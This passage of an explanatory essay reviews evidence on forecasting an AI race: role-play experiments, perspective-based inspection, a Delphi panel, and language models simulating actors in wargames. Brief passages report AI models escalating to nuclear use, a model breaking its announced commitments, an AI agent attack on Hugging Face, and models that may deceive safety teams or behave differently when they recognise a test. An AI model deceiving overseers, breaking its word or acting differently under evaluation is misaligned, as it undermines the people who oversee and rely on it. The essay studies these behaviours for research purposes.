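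| Conflicts | Method | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine | Guessing | 28% |
| Nine | Role thinking by students (107 forecasts) | 33% |
| Nine | Role thinking by naval postgraduates (101 forecasts) | 31% |
| Nine | Simulated interaction | 60% |
| Eight | Unaided judgement by students (357 forecasts) | 32% |
| Eight | Forecasts by game theorists (102 forecasts) | 31% |
| Eight | Simulated interaction (105 forecasts) | 62% |

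The naval postgraduates, whom Green and Armstrong classed as experts, did no better than second-year students, and neither group did much better than guessing. Role thinking might still help a little, because with 107 forecasts the students' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 42%, but even 42% is well short of 60%.

*Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) explains why interaction might help. If a company makes a union an offer, a forecaster has to predict the union's reply, then the company's next offer, and so on until they settle. A mistake at any point can make the later predictions wrong. Role players don't have to predict the exchange because they carry it out. Armstrong also suspects that experts are better at working out what people should do than what they will do, which would fit the game theorists' results.

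### From labour disputes to an AI race

The conflicts had already ended, so the researchers could choose them knowing how they turned out. Armstrong warns that researchers may pick cases because the outcome would surprise experts, which makes experts look worse than they are.

Testing only conflicts with surprising endings could greatly exaggerate the advantage of role playing. In an invented example, seven conflicts in ten end as most people expect and three end in a surprise. People thinking alone correctly predict 80% of the ordinary conflicts and 10% of the surprising ones, for an average of 59%. Role players correctly predict 60% of both. They would therefore lead by 60% to 10% in a test of only the surprising conflicts, but by 60% to 59% across all ten.

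This seems to have happened in one earlier study. Armstrong reported that, in five real situations, role playing was right in 56% of 143 predictions and unaided experts in only 16% of 172. With four options, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so something about the cases probably misled the experts. Green answered part of this objection by adding three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists prefer, and the theorists' overall score was still no better than the students'.

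The success rate also depended on the answer options. A 28% chance of guessing correctly implies that the researchers gave forecasters about three or four possible decisions per conflict, including the real one. If only half of the lists had included the real decision, the 60% success rate would have fallen to 30%. Somebody mapping an AI race has no such list and has to come up with the possible decisions first.

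Green and Armstrong also produced all the figures in the table, partly from the same conflicts, so the two studies are not independent evidence. No outside team seems to have repeated the comparison. When Armstrong searched for other evidence, he found that lawyers and psychologists used role play widely but had rarely checked whether it predicted anything.

Armstrong expects role playing to have its largest advantage when two parties in conflict face a big change, because experts' past experience is then a poor guide. A confrontation between a developer that has just built AGI and a government that wants to seize it would fit this description. The players might not need to be officials, since the little evidence he found suggests that students give similar results.

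But a race usually has more than two parties, and role play has done less well in contests with many participants. From 1908, Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to predict whom the American party out of office would nominate for president. By 1984, they had been right 13 times out of 18. In the 12 contests that had opinion polls, the conventions were no more accurate than the polls, with each right eight times.

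A race also involves a long series of decisions. If a role play predicted each one correctly 60% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get five in a row right only about 8% of the time. Nobody has owned an AGI, so the players also have less experience to draw on than people who play union negotiators, who know roughly what a strike is like.

Avin and colleagues cite Green and Armstrong's research to support their own AI role plays. But they encourage players, as a rule of thumb, to include some actions the players consider unlikely. This is a good way to find new scenarios, but it makes the games a poor match for the method that scored 60%.

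A team that wants a forecast could instead repeatedly play out one clash between two actors, such as investors threatening to withhold money from a developer. Armstrong suggests about ten sessions, half of them with a differently worded description of the situation. If the investors pay in eight of the ten, the team forecasts an 80% chance that they will pay. Maps that people draw alone deserve much less weight as forecasts.

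Armstrong also advises organisers to assign roles before describing the situation, because a role changes how people read the facts. In one experiment he cites, people made substantially different forecasts from identical data depending on whether they played a cost analyst or a market analyst. This is a reason to hope that different roles will produce different scenarios when mapping an AI race, though a forecaster might see the effect as bias.

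### Who thought of which harms?

Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger came close to testing whether more viewpoints produce better foresight in *Anticipating Impacts* (2023). They asked residents of the European Union to write a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, in which generative AI harms the news. The writers were news consumers, content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) or IT workers, whom the researchers called technology developers.

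The researchers collected 156 stories, 52 from each group. They removed 20 that were off topic and 17 that an AI might have written, which left 119. They then sorted the harms in the stories into 50 kinds and recorded which groups had raised each kind.

| Group | Stories | Kinds of harm raised | Raised by no other group | Examples raised by no other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 35 | 33 | 11 | Mental harm, tiring of the news |
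| Technology developers | 43 | 30 | 5 | Loss of control over AI, lack of regulation |
| Content creators | 41 | 26 | 4 | Confusing journalism with advertising |

All three groups raised nine of the 50 harms, including job losses, fake news and political polarisation. Another 21 were each raised by two groups, and the remaining 20 by only one. If the researchers had asked only news consumers, they would have missed 17 harms. Consumers and developers together raised 46.

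Luck could produce a similar pattern, so this is weaker evidence for using several viewpoints than it looks. Suppose one writer in 50 thinks of a particular harm, whatever their job. With groups of these sizes, the chance that exactly one group mentions it is about one in three. To rule out luck, the researchers would need to collect 119 stories from consumers alone and see whether they still found fewer kinds of harm.

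The count also depends on how the harms are labelled. Developers raised "hacking" and consumers raised "cybersecurity", which many people would treat as the same harm. Merging them would leave 49 harms, 18 of them raised by only one group. Two researchers independently sorted the first 30 stories, but one of them sorted the rest alone, so a different reader might have divided the harms differently.

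The groups also did not always raise the harms one would expect them to. Only consumers' stories included copyright problems, although content creators have the most to lose from them. An actor's map may therefore omit a danger that others would expect it to include.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the writers' own experience from the effect of their instructions. Each writer had to choose a main character from their own group, so developers wrote about developers. Consumers might have raised the same harms as developers if they had written about developers too. A better test would give some people in each group a main character from another group.

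The researchers added this instruction because participants in a pilot with 30 Dutch people reported trouble imagining unfamiliar characters. This feedback is only informal, but it is a reason to have a real investor draw the investors' map instead of asking an engineer to pretend to be one.

People's backgrounds may affect what they foresee even when they aren't assigned a character. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, had 106 people in the United States write stories about the good or bad effects of personal chatbots. The effects they foresaw varied with their social background and their attitudes to AI.

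### Designers, testers and users

Software engineers have a better way to measure coverage, because they can plant a known number of mistakes in a document and count how many of them readers find. Basili, Green and colleagues did this with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996). The documents described what a piece of software should do. Two came from NASA, and the others were for a cash machine and a parking garage.

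On a Monday, each developer looked for defects with NASA's usual technique. That Wednesday, the researchers taught each developer to read as a designer, a tester or a user of the software and gave them two new documents. Those reading as designers sketched a design from the document, testers wrote tests and users wrote a manual. All of them also answered questions about problems they met along the way.

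Basili and colleagues then grouped the individual results into imaginary teams of three and counted every defect that at least one member had found. Perspective teams had one designer, one tester and one user. The researchers ran the experiment with 12 people in 1994 and, after some improvements, with 14 others in 1995.

| Run and documents | Defects found by usual teams | Defects found by perspective teams | *p* |
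|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, cash machine and garage | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| 1994, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| 1995, cash machine and garage | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

The *p* column shows how often a difference at least this favourable to perspectives would occur by chance if the technique had no effect. Both 1995 results are significant at the usual 5% level, but neither 1994 result is.

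Practice could explain some of the improvement, because everyone used the usual technique first. Basili and colleagues had no control group that kept using it on the second day. They left one out because they had few volunteers, each costing more than $1,000 in working time, and wanted all of them to benefit from the training.

The perspective teams' advantage also probably did not come from their members noticing different things. In 1995, the average reader found 24.6% of the defects in the cash-machine and garage documents with the usual technique and 32.1% with a perspective. Pooling three people's findings multiplied these figures by 1.96 and 1.94 respectively. If the designer, tester and user had been finding very different defects, pooling should have helped their teams much more than it helped teams using the usual technique.

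Different perspectives may still have contributed something, since better readers leave fewer defects for their teammates to find. But most of the gain probably came from each person reading more effectively, perhaps because they had something to write. So for a race map, asking someone to draft a letter from investors to the board may work better than asking them to think like an investor.

The perspectives overlapped more on familiar material. In 1995, designers, testers and users all found the same eight of the 15 defects in one NASA document, but only five of the 29 in the cash-machine document. Several participants said they were tempted to go back to their usual technique with the NASA documents. AI specialists could likewise fall back on a story they already know, whichever actor they represent.

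### What happened when others repeated the test?

Several later experiments supported the findings of Basili and colleagues. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists some of them, including replications by He and Carver and by Maldonado and colleagues. In another, Miller and colleagues found that 50 trained students caught errors more effectively with perspectives than with a checklist of common defects.

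*IACDM* (2026), a paper about AI-assisted software development, reports a less favourable result from 2000, when Regnell and colleagues found no significant difference between the perspectives. This fits the doubt about pooling, because there is little to gain from combining perspectives that perform the same way.

Nearly 20 years after the original experiment, a blogger reanalysed its data. Shape of Code's *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (2015) reports that the type of document and the order of reading affected how many defects people found, but the technique made no noticeable difference. The reanalysis covered individuals, so it does not directly contradict the result for teams. Basili and colleagues had themselves found a significant benefit for individuals in only one of four comparisons.

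A meta-analysis combines many experiments, so it carries more weight than any one of them. *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009), a meta-analysis, found no clear positive effect on teams. Perspectives worked better than having no particular method but worse than a checklist. It also found strong signs of researcher bias.

The result for checklists should worry anyone planning a multi-viewpoint roadmap. The Prague group's table of actors and interventions is already a checklist. One patient person could go through it in an afternoon and might find as many branches as five people who each represent an actor. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for an AI race, but a team could easily do so by giving the table to a colleague who had not seen its maps.

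Readers can usually find a defect using only the document and their general knowledge, but a scenario may depend on facts that only one actor knows, such as an investor's plan to withdraw money. A checklist cannot supply facts that its author never had. Bringing in people who know different things could therefore help more with scenarios than with defects, but the inspection experiments could not measure this benefit because they gave every reader the same document.

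### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own. It ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would cause by 2030. An outcome counted as a catastrophe if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from an AI race at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at about 7% if those companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

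Despite its large panel, the study does not show whether developers and officials foresee different dangers, because it does not compare the two groups' ratings. A comparison would be weak anyway. Of the experts who gave an employer, only nine worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government, compared with 102 at universities.

The study allows a rough comparison between specialists and the whole panel. Experts estimated severity only for risks in their own areas, but everyone could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Specialists gave an AI race one of the three highest severity scores, but it was not among the five concerns the whole panel chose most often. Overreliance on AI ranked higher as a concern (eighth) than by severity (20th).

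People who study AI races may understand a danger that others overlook, or they may exaggerate the importance of their own subject. The two questions also differed, since someone can be concerned about a common but moderate harm. The comparison shows that a ranking depends partly on who is asked and how, but it doesn't show who is right.

The study is a limited test of coverage because the experts rated a fixed list of 24 categories. They could explain their ratings in writing but could not add categories. Peter Slattery, one of the study's organisers, and his colleagues had made the list earlier by sorting 1,725 risks from existing frameworks. No one can score the accuracy of the estimates before 2030, and the organisers warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

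Showing experts one another's answers between Delphi rounds can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also lead someone to abandon an unusual idea that the team mapping the race would want to keep. The team should therefore save everyone's first answers.

### Why can a longer list make forecasts worse?

Suppose the merged map includes this story. China steals a leading American model, the United States finds out within a month, American hackers sabotage a Chinese data centre in revenge, and China attacks an American data centre in return. Say the theft has a 40% chance. If it happens, there is a 50% chance that the United States finds out in time, then a 30% chance of sabotage, then a 50% chance of the final attack. The chance of the whole story is

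0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03

or 3%. Every added step makes the story easier to picture and gives a reason for what comes next. Readers may therefore find it more convincing than the bare statement that China steals a model, which is more than 13 times as likely.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. In one of their experiments, some professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the probability of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and their estimates were higher on average.

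Overestimating the chance of each story can do more damage when a map contains more stories. If a map has ten detailed stories, each with a 3% chance, and only one can happen, together they have a 30% chance. That leaves 70% for events that nobody mapped. A reader who finds every story plausible might give each one 10%, for a total of 100%, and see no need to prepare for a surprise. With only four stories, the same reader would have left 60% for everything else.

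Adding up risks from a long list can also mislead. The Delphi experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The study's organisers caution against inferring a high overall probability from the results, because they did not ask the experts to estimate one and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

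But extra scenarios can improve a forecast of an event that can happen in several ways. Suppose a developer puts the chance that someone steals its model this year at 5%, because it has thought only of hackers. Mapping the race from other viewpoints adds two more routes, theft through a bribed employee and theft through a careless supplier, each with a 3% chance. If at most one of these thefts can happen, the chance of a theft is 11%.

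The forecast should therefore be about whether anyone steals the model, by any means. The map should still show each route separately, because better passwords will not stop an employee who already has access.

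## Can language models play the missing actors?

Role-played races are slow to run, and their players tend to come from the same few circles. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can play a Chinese official, an investor or a regulator on request. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, say models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people need months to play dozens. Both researchers work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

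With so many games, a designer can change one condition and keep the rest the same. Suppose company A releases an untested AGI in three games out of ten when it can see its rival's test results, and in five out of ten when it can't. That difference could easily be luck. Luck would be a very unlikely explanation if the figures were 60 out of 200 and 100 out of 200, but 400 games with human players would be too expensive to run.

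### How a simulated race works

Each actor starts with a prompt, a written description of its role. In the method described by *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), a program sends the model this description and the history of the game, and the model replies with the actor's next action. Once every actor has responded, a model acting as adjudicator writes an account of what happened. The adjudicator has to settle conflicts between the actors' plans and invent outside events, such as an earthquake that damages a chip factory. Its account becomes part of the history for the next turn.

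A prompt can include most of what a mapmaker would write on an actor's sheet. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés took part in a game with an AI-powered adversary. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes such an adversary as a basic model of a state's objectives, institutions, constraints and thresholds for escalation.

Players can also have public and private moves, so a company might announce a pause and secretly keep training. Kenneth Payne tested something similar in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a simulation of nuclear crises between two states. The players were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Both sides announced their intentions at the same time, then acted, so each had to decide whether to believe the other. Payne writes in King's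 College London's *Shall we play a game* that in games without a deadline, Claude usually kept its word while the stakes were low, but did more than it had announced once the crisis grew.

An open-source simulation published in 2026 applies these ideas to the AI race. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's chat model plays DeepSeek. The companies compete for computing power, money and influence. The United States and China also appear, but no model plays them. The program updates their resources, and a jury of three models revises their values, such as tolerance for risk, once a year.

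Each turn lasts a year. The companies can send one another short messages, then each chooses up to two actions without seeing the others' choices. The seven available actions include buying computing power, weakening a competitor's influence and lobbying their government. A jury checks that the proposals follow the rules, the program carries them out, and another jury rates each company's behaviour and the state of the world.

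The developers ran dozens of three-year games. After a breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work, the companies tended to become more open. When the US partly nationalised computing power and China placed its labs under state oversight, the companies concentrated on gathering resources. Games in which the companies exchanged messages ended with higher ratings for the world's prosperity.

The developers present these findings as preliminary because three turns are too few to show where a race settles. The companies also always told the truth about their actions, so the benefit of messages is weak evidence about a treaty that a player might secretly break, as players in Intelligence Rising often did. The juries consist of Claude, GPT and Gemini, so three of the four players were partly rated by their own kind of model.

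The list of actions is a bigger limitation for a mapmaker. Companies in the game cannot release a model, hold one back for tests, steal a rival's or agree to pause. The game also has no investors, safety researchers or regulators, so it leaves out most of the actors that a company's own map tends to miss. The developers call it a proof of concept and are considering adding international agreements and verifiable safety commitments.

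### Where does the escalation come from?

League and Dawson had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

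Payne's models had used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. In an essay for War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blamed the text models learn from, which contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect the cause is the goals the game sets, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game also let players describe any move, while Payne's players chose from a menu.

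| | Players set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Players describe any move | War avoided (League and Dawson's first two versions) | Nuclear use (their third version) |
| Players choose from a menu | Missing from both studies | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games (Payne) |

League and Dawson propose filling all four cells with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario. Until somebody does, the results in the table come from different models and crises as well as different rules.

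The same doubt applies to a simulated AI race. If the designer tells company A to reach AGI before its rivals, the company may race because of that instruction. Similarly, companies in the laboratory simulation bought more computing power when their scores depended more on resources, and showed more restraint when the jury's ratings counted for more. A designer who wants to know whether the actors would race should therefore include a version in which the actors choose their own aims.

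More runs cannot correct a bias in the model. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher with a thumb on the scale, who can weigh a steak a hundred times and get the same wrong answer. Suppose real company boards would approve an untested release 20% of the time, but the model playing a board approves it 60% of the time. A thousand runs would put the figure between about 57% and 63%, which would look precise but be about 40 points too high. Only a comparison with something outside the model, such as the decisions of real people, could reveal the error.

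### Do models choose as people do?

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), the best-known comparison of language models with experts, is now old. In it, national security experts and language models responded to a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They agreed on many points, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers shifted with changes to the scenario. In another early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), eight copies of a model played eight invented countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models tested in that study were prone to sudden escalation.

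A more recent paper, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six models with students in four simulations from American university courses, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. Groups of students had played 22 actors, including China, Qatar, Amazon and the Red Cross. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action, with three to six options for each. The models then received the same briefings and options. The table shows how often each model made the same choice as the students.

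| Model | Round 1 (63 decisions) | Round 2 (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

With three to six options, random guessing would match the students' choices between 17% and 33% of the time. The best models clearly beat that in the first round, but no model clearly beat it in the second, after the players had seen the results of their first choices. This is a problem for simulating a race, which consists mostly of later rounds.

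The low scores do not prove that the models played badly. Only one group of students seems to have played each actor, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first. If two groups of students agreed only 35% of the time, Gemini and ChatGPT would be doing almost as well as people. The students were also not experts, so a Qatari diplomat might have disagreed with both them and the models.

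All six models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability, cooperation and lower risk, and reasoned little about how to beat an opponent. Yet both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. A mapmaker should therefore record what a simulated actor does separately from the reasons it gives, because peaceful language can accompany an aggressive move.

*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) describes a general mismatch between what developers check in such agents and what a scientific simulation needs. A model playing an investor can sound convincing without making the choices an investor would make. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds that if a model's answers reflect a stable tendency, they should not change with the wording of a question, but earlier research shows that they can.

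Human players are imperfect too. Western players in Intelligence Rising found it hard to play China, and people who imagined themselves in another actor's place did barely better than guessing in Green and Armstrong's tests. League and Dawson think it is fair to compare AI players with human players rather than with perfect ones.

### Five ways to be misled

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames run with language models should not guide planning or policy without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument for their safety that outsiders can check. The paper names five failures: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation through adjudication and failure of strategic imagination. Each could plausibly occur in a wargame about an AI race.

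Decision laundering would present a choice somebody has already made as a finding. Suppose a developer's management wants to skip its three-month safety pause. It writes a prompt for an unusually impatient investor, runs 500 games and tells the board that the company went bankrupt in 80% of them. The figure depends on one sentence in the investor's prompt, but the board sees only the percentage. If the untested model later causes harm, management can blame the simulation.

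Adjudication is opaque when readers can't see why an action succeeded. If Beijing tries to steal a model, the adjudicator decides whether the theft works, and that decision may settle the race. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measures how much such rulings vary. It uses an exercise about the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, with seven roles that include the lab, a regulator, rival labs and the next generation of AI agents. The players followed a fixed script and the dice rolls stayed the same, so only the adjudicator could change the results of the 378 actions.

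When a model could adjust a difficulty score from the rulebook, repeating its rulings changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes. When it set the difficulty freely, 14% to 16% changed. If the ending of a race depended on five rulings, each with an independent 15% chance of changing, at least one would change in 56% of repeats, compared with 23% if the chance were 5%. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but most of the reversals cancelled out, so the total number of successes changed by only eight. An average over many games could hide such reversals completely.

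Epstein did not test which rulings were right. A rulebook can be consistently wrong, for example if it makes every theft too easy. One of the exercise's published findings rested on only 15 rulings, so he recommends reporting how many rulings each conclusion rests on. A reader of a simulated race could then see whether a finding such as "theft usually decides the winner" is based on 15 rulings or 1,500.

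An adjudicator can cause escalation by making a player's move more hostile than the player intended. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* reports that poor adjudication often invents new plans for the players. Suppose company A says it will delay its release to run more tests, and the adjudicator writes that A is using the delay to train a secret, larger model. The rival state then attacks A's data centres over something A never chose to do. The map would show an aggressive company and a frightened state, even though the adjudicator started the conflict. Keeping each player's original move next to the adjudicator's account would expose the mistake.

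Players that lack strategic imagination repeat stories they already know. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model trained on *AI 2027* could likewise have China steal the best American model in every game, even if China is already ahead. League and Dawson suggest starting with a historical case and changing more and more of it to find out when a model stops repeating history. A designer could do the same with *AI 2027* by first putting China in the lead, then removing the theft, and so on.

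### Why role collapse defeats the purpose

Role collapse happens when the different actors a model plays start to give similar answers. The investor, the safety team and the Chinese official might all recommend a balanced approach and more dialogue, because the same model, with the same habits, wrote all three answers.

Suppose five people draw separate maps, and each has a 20% chance of thinking of a particular obscure branch. If their ideas are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If five simulated actors all share the same ideas, the chance stays at 20%. Their five maps would cover no more than one map does, and the team could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

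Some evidence points towards this danger. *AI Arms and Influence* reports that the models in *Human vs. Machine* could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. DeepSeek's model in the laboratory simulation kept becoming more open and democratic than its assigned values suggested. It may have been drifting towards behaving like a helpful chatbot, but the developers are not sure, and suggest that the game's design may reward such behaviour or that China may gain if the US slows down to work on safety.

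Using a different model for each actor may help only a little. Solopova and colleagues' six models scored 0.41 for agreement with one another, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the students lowered the score to 0.39. The drop is tiny, but it gives no sign that a group of models is as varied as one that includes people.

Models can also share a national bias. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites an evaluation based on United Nations Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. A simulated Beijing could therefore reflect a Western idea of Beijing, which is mirror imaging again. Writing the prompt in Chinese might change the answers. League and Dawson cite research that found models give more regime-friendly answers in the languages of countries that tightly control their press. But answers in Chinese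 may reflect what Chinese media print rather than what officials privately think.

Panda and Reddie stress that human players bring professional habits and unspoken beliefs that might never come up in an interview. Cohen (2026) similarly argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model able to mirror human decisions would not capture how weird people are. A model's output can suggest that some investors would withhold a payment, but it can't show that a particular investor plans to.

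Giving simulated actors different information can make them more distinct than giving them different job titles. If a real investor writes the private half of the simulated investor's prompt, and the other players never see it, the simulated investor has a reason to act differently from them. But the model is then only working out the consequences of a viewpoint that the real investor supplied.

### Proposing branches for people to check

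A simulated actor is probably most useful for suggesting branches that nobody on the team has considered. The team can reject an unrealistic suggestion in a few minutes, but a company could lose its model because of a branch the team missed. Suppose a model playing customers, competitors and the owner of the rented computers proposes 40 branches for the three-month pause. At five minutes each, the team could review them all in under three and a half hours. Finding two new ones might justify that time, even if the team rejects the other 38.

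This use doesn't require estimating how often a branch happens, so a biased model can still contribute. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* treats hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as the key to making such games work. Hallucination would ruin a forecast, however. The team should check each suggestion against the actor's sheet, as it does for branches that appear on only one map, with help from somebody who knows the actor's work.

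Several organisations use models alongside human players rather than in their place. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a wargame for students in which models create detailed scenarios. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a system that lets intelligence officers try out AI assistants during a game. In a review of AI tools for wargames, ARI sees a near-term use for models in showing participants differing strategic viewpoints, although role collapse would limit their ability to do this.

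The AI system is a special case among the missing actors because a language model is at least related to it, whereas a human player has to imagine how a machine would behave. League and Dawson argue that wargames should study AI decision makers because people will increasingly make strategic decisions with AI's help. Matlin likewise thinks the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test models that could influence decisions. A developer could put its own model in the AI's role and see whether it deceives the simulated safety team. Bad behaviour would reveal a branch worth adding to the map, but good behaviour would prove less, since the model might recognise the game as a test and its successors might act differently.

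### A test of added coverage

To test whether simulated viewpoints improve coverage, researchers could ask 100 teams to map the same race, then give each team one more hour and one of five kinds of help, assigned at random. Each kind of help would offer the same number of suggestions, because a longer list would lead teams to more branches through length alone. Judges who didn't know where a branch came from would decide whether it was possible and whether it duplicated another. The results in this table are invented.

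| Help during the extra hour | New, possible branches per team |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A checklist of actors and actions | 4 |
| A model, asked simply what is missing | 6 |
| The same model, playing the missing actors | 6 |
| People who do those actors' jobs | 9 |

In this example the model is useful, but role-playing adds nothing, because the same model finds as many branches when asked for them directly. A simulated viewpoint would have to do better than both this direct request and the checklist. It should also be compared with real practitioners. If the simulated investors found only one in ten of the branches that real investors found, the model could not replace them, however many other ideas it produced.

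Researchers could also test a model on events that took place after its training ended. For example, they could tell a model whose training data ends in August 2026 that several AI companies have publicly supported a slowdown, ask it to play their customers, and check whether it proposes the lawsuit that subscribers filed in September 2026. One success could be luck, so the test would need dozens of such events, chosen by somebody who had not seen the model's answers. It would also need to limit how many branches the model can propose, since a list of a thousand would probably include a lawsuit.
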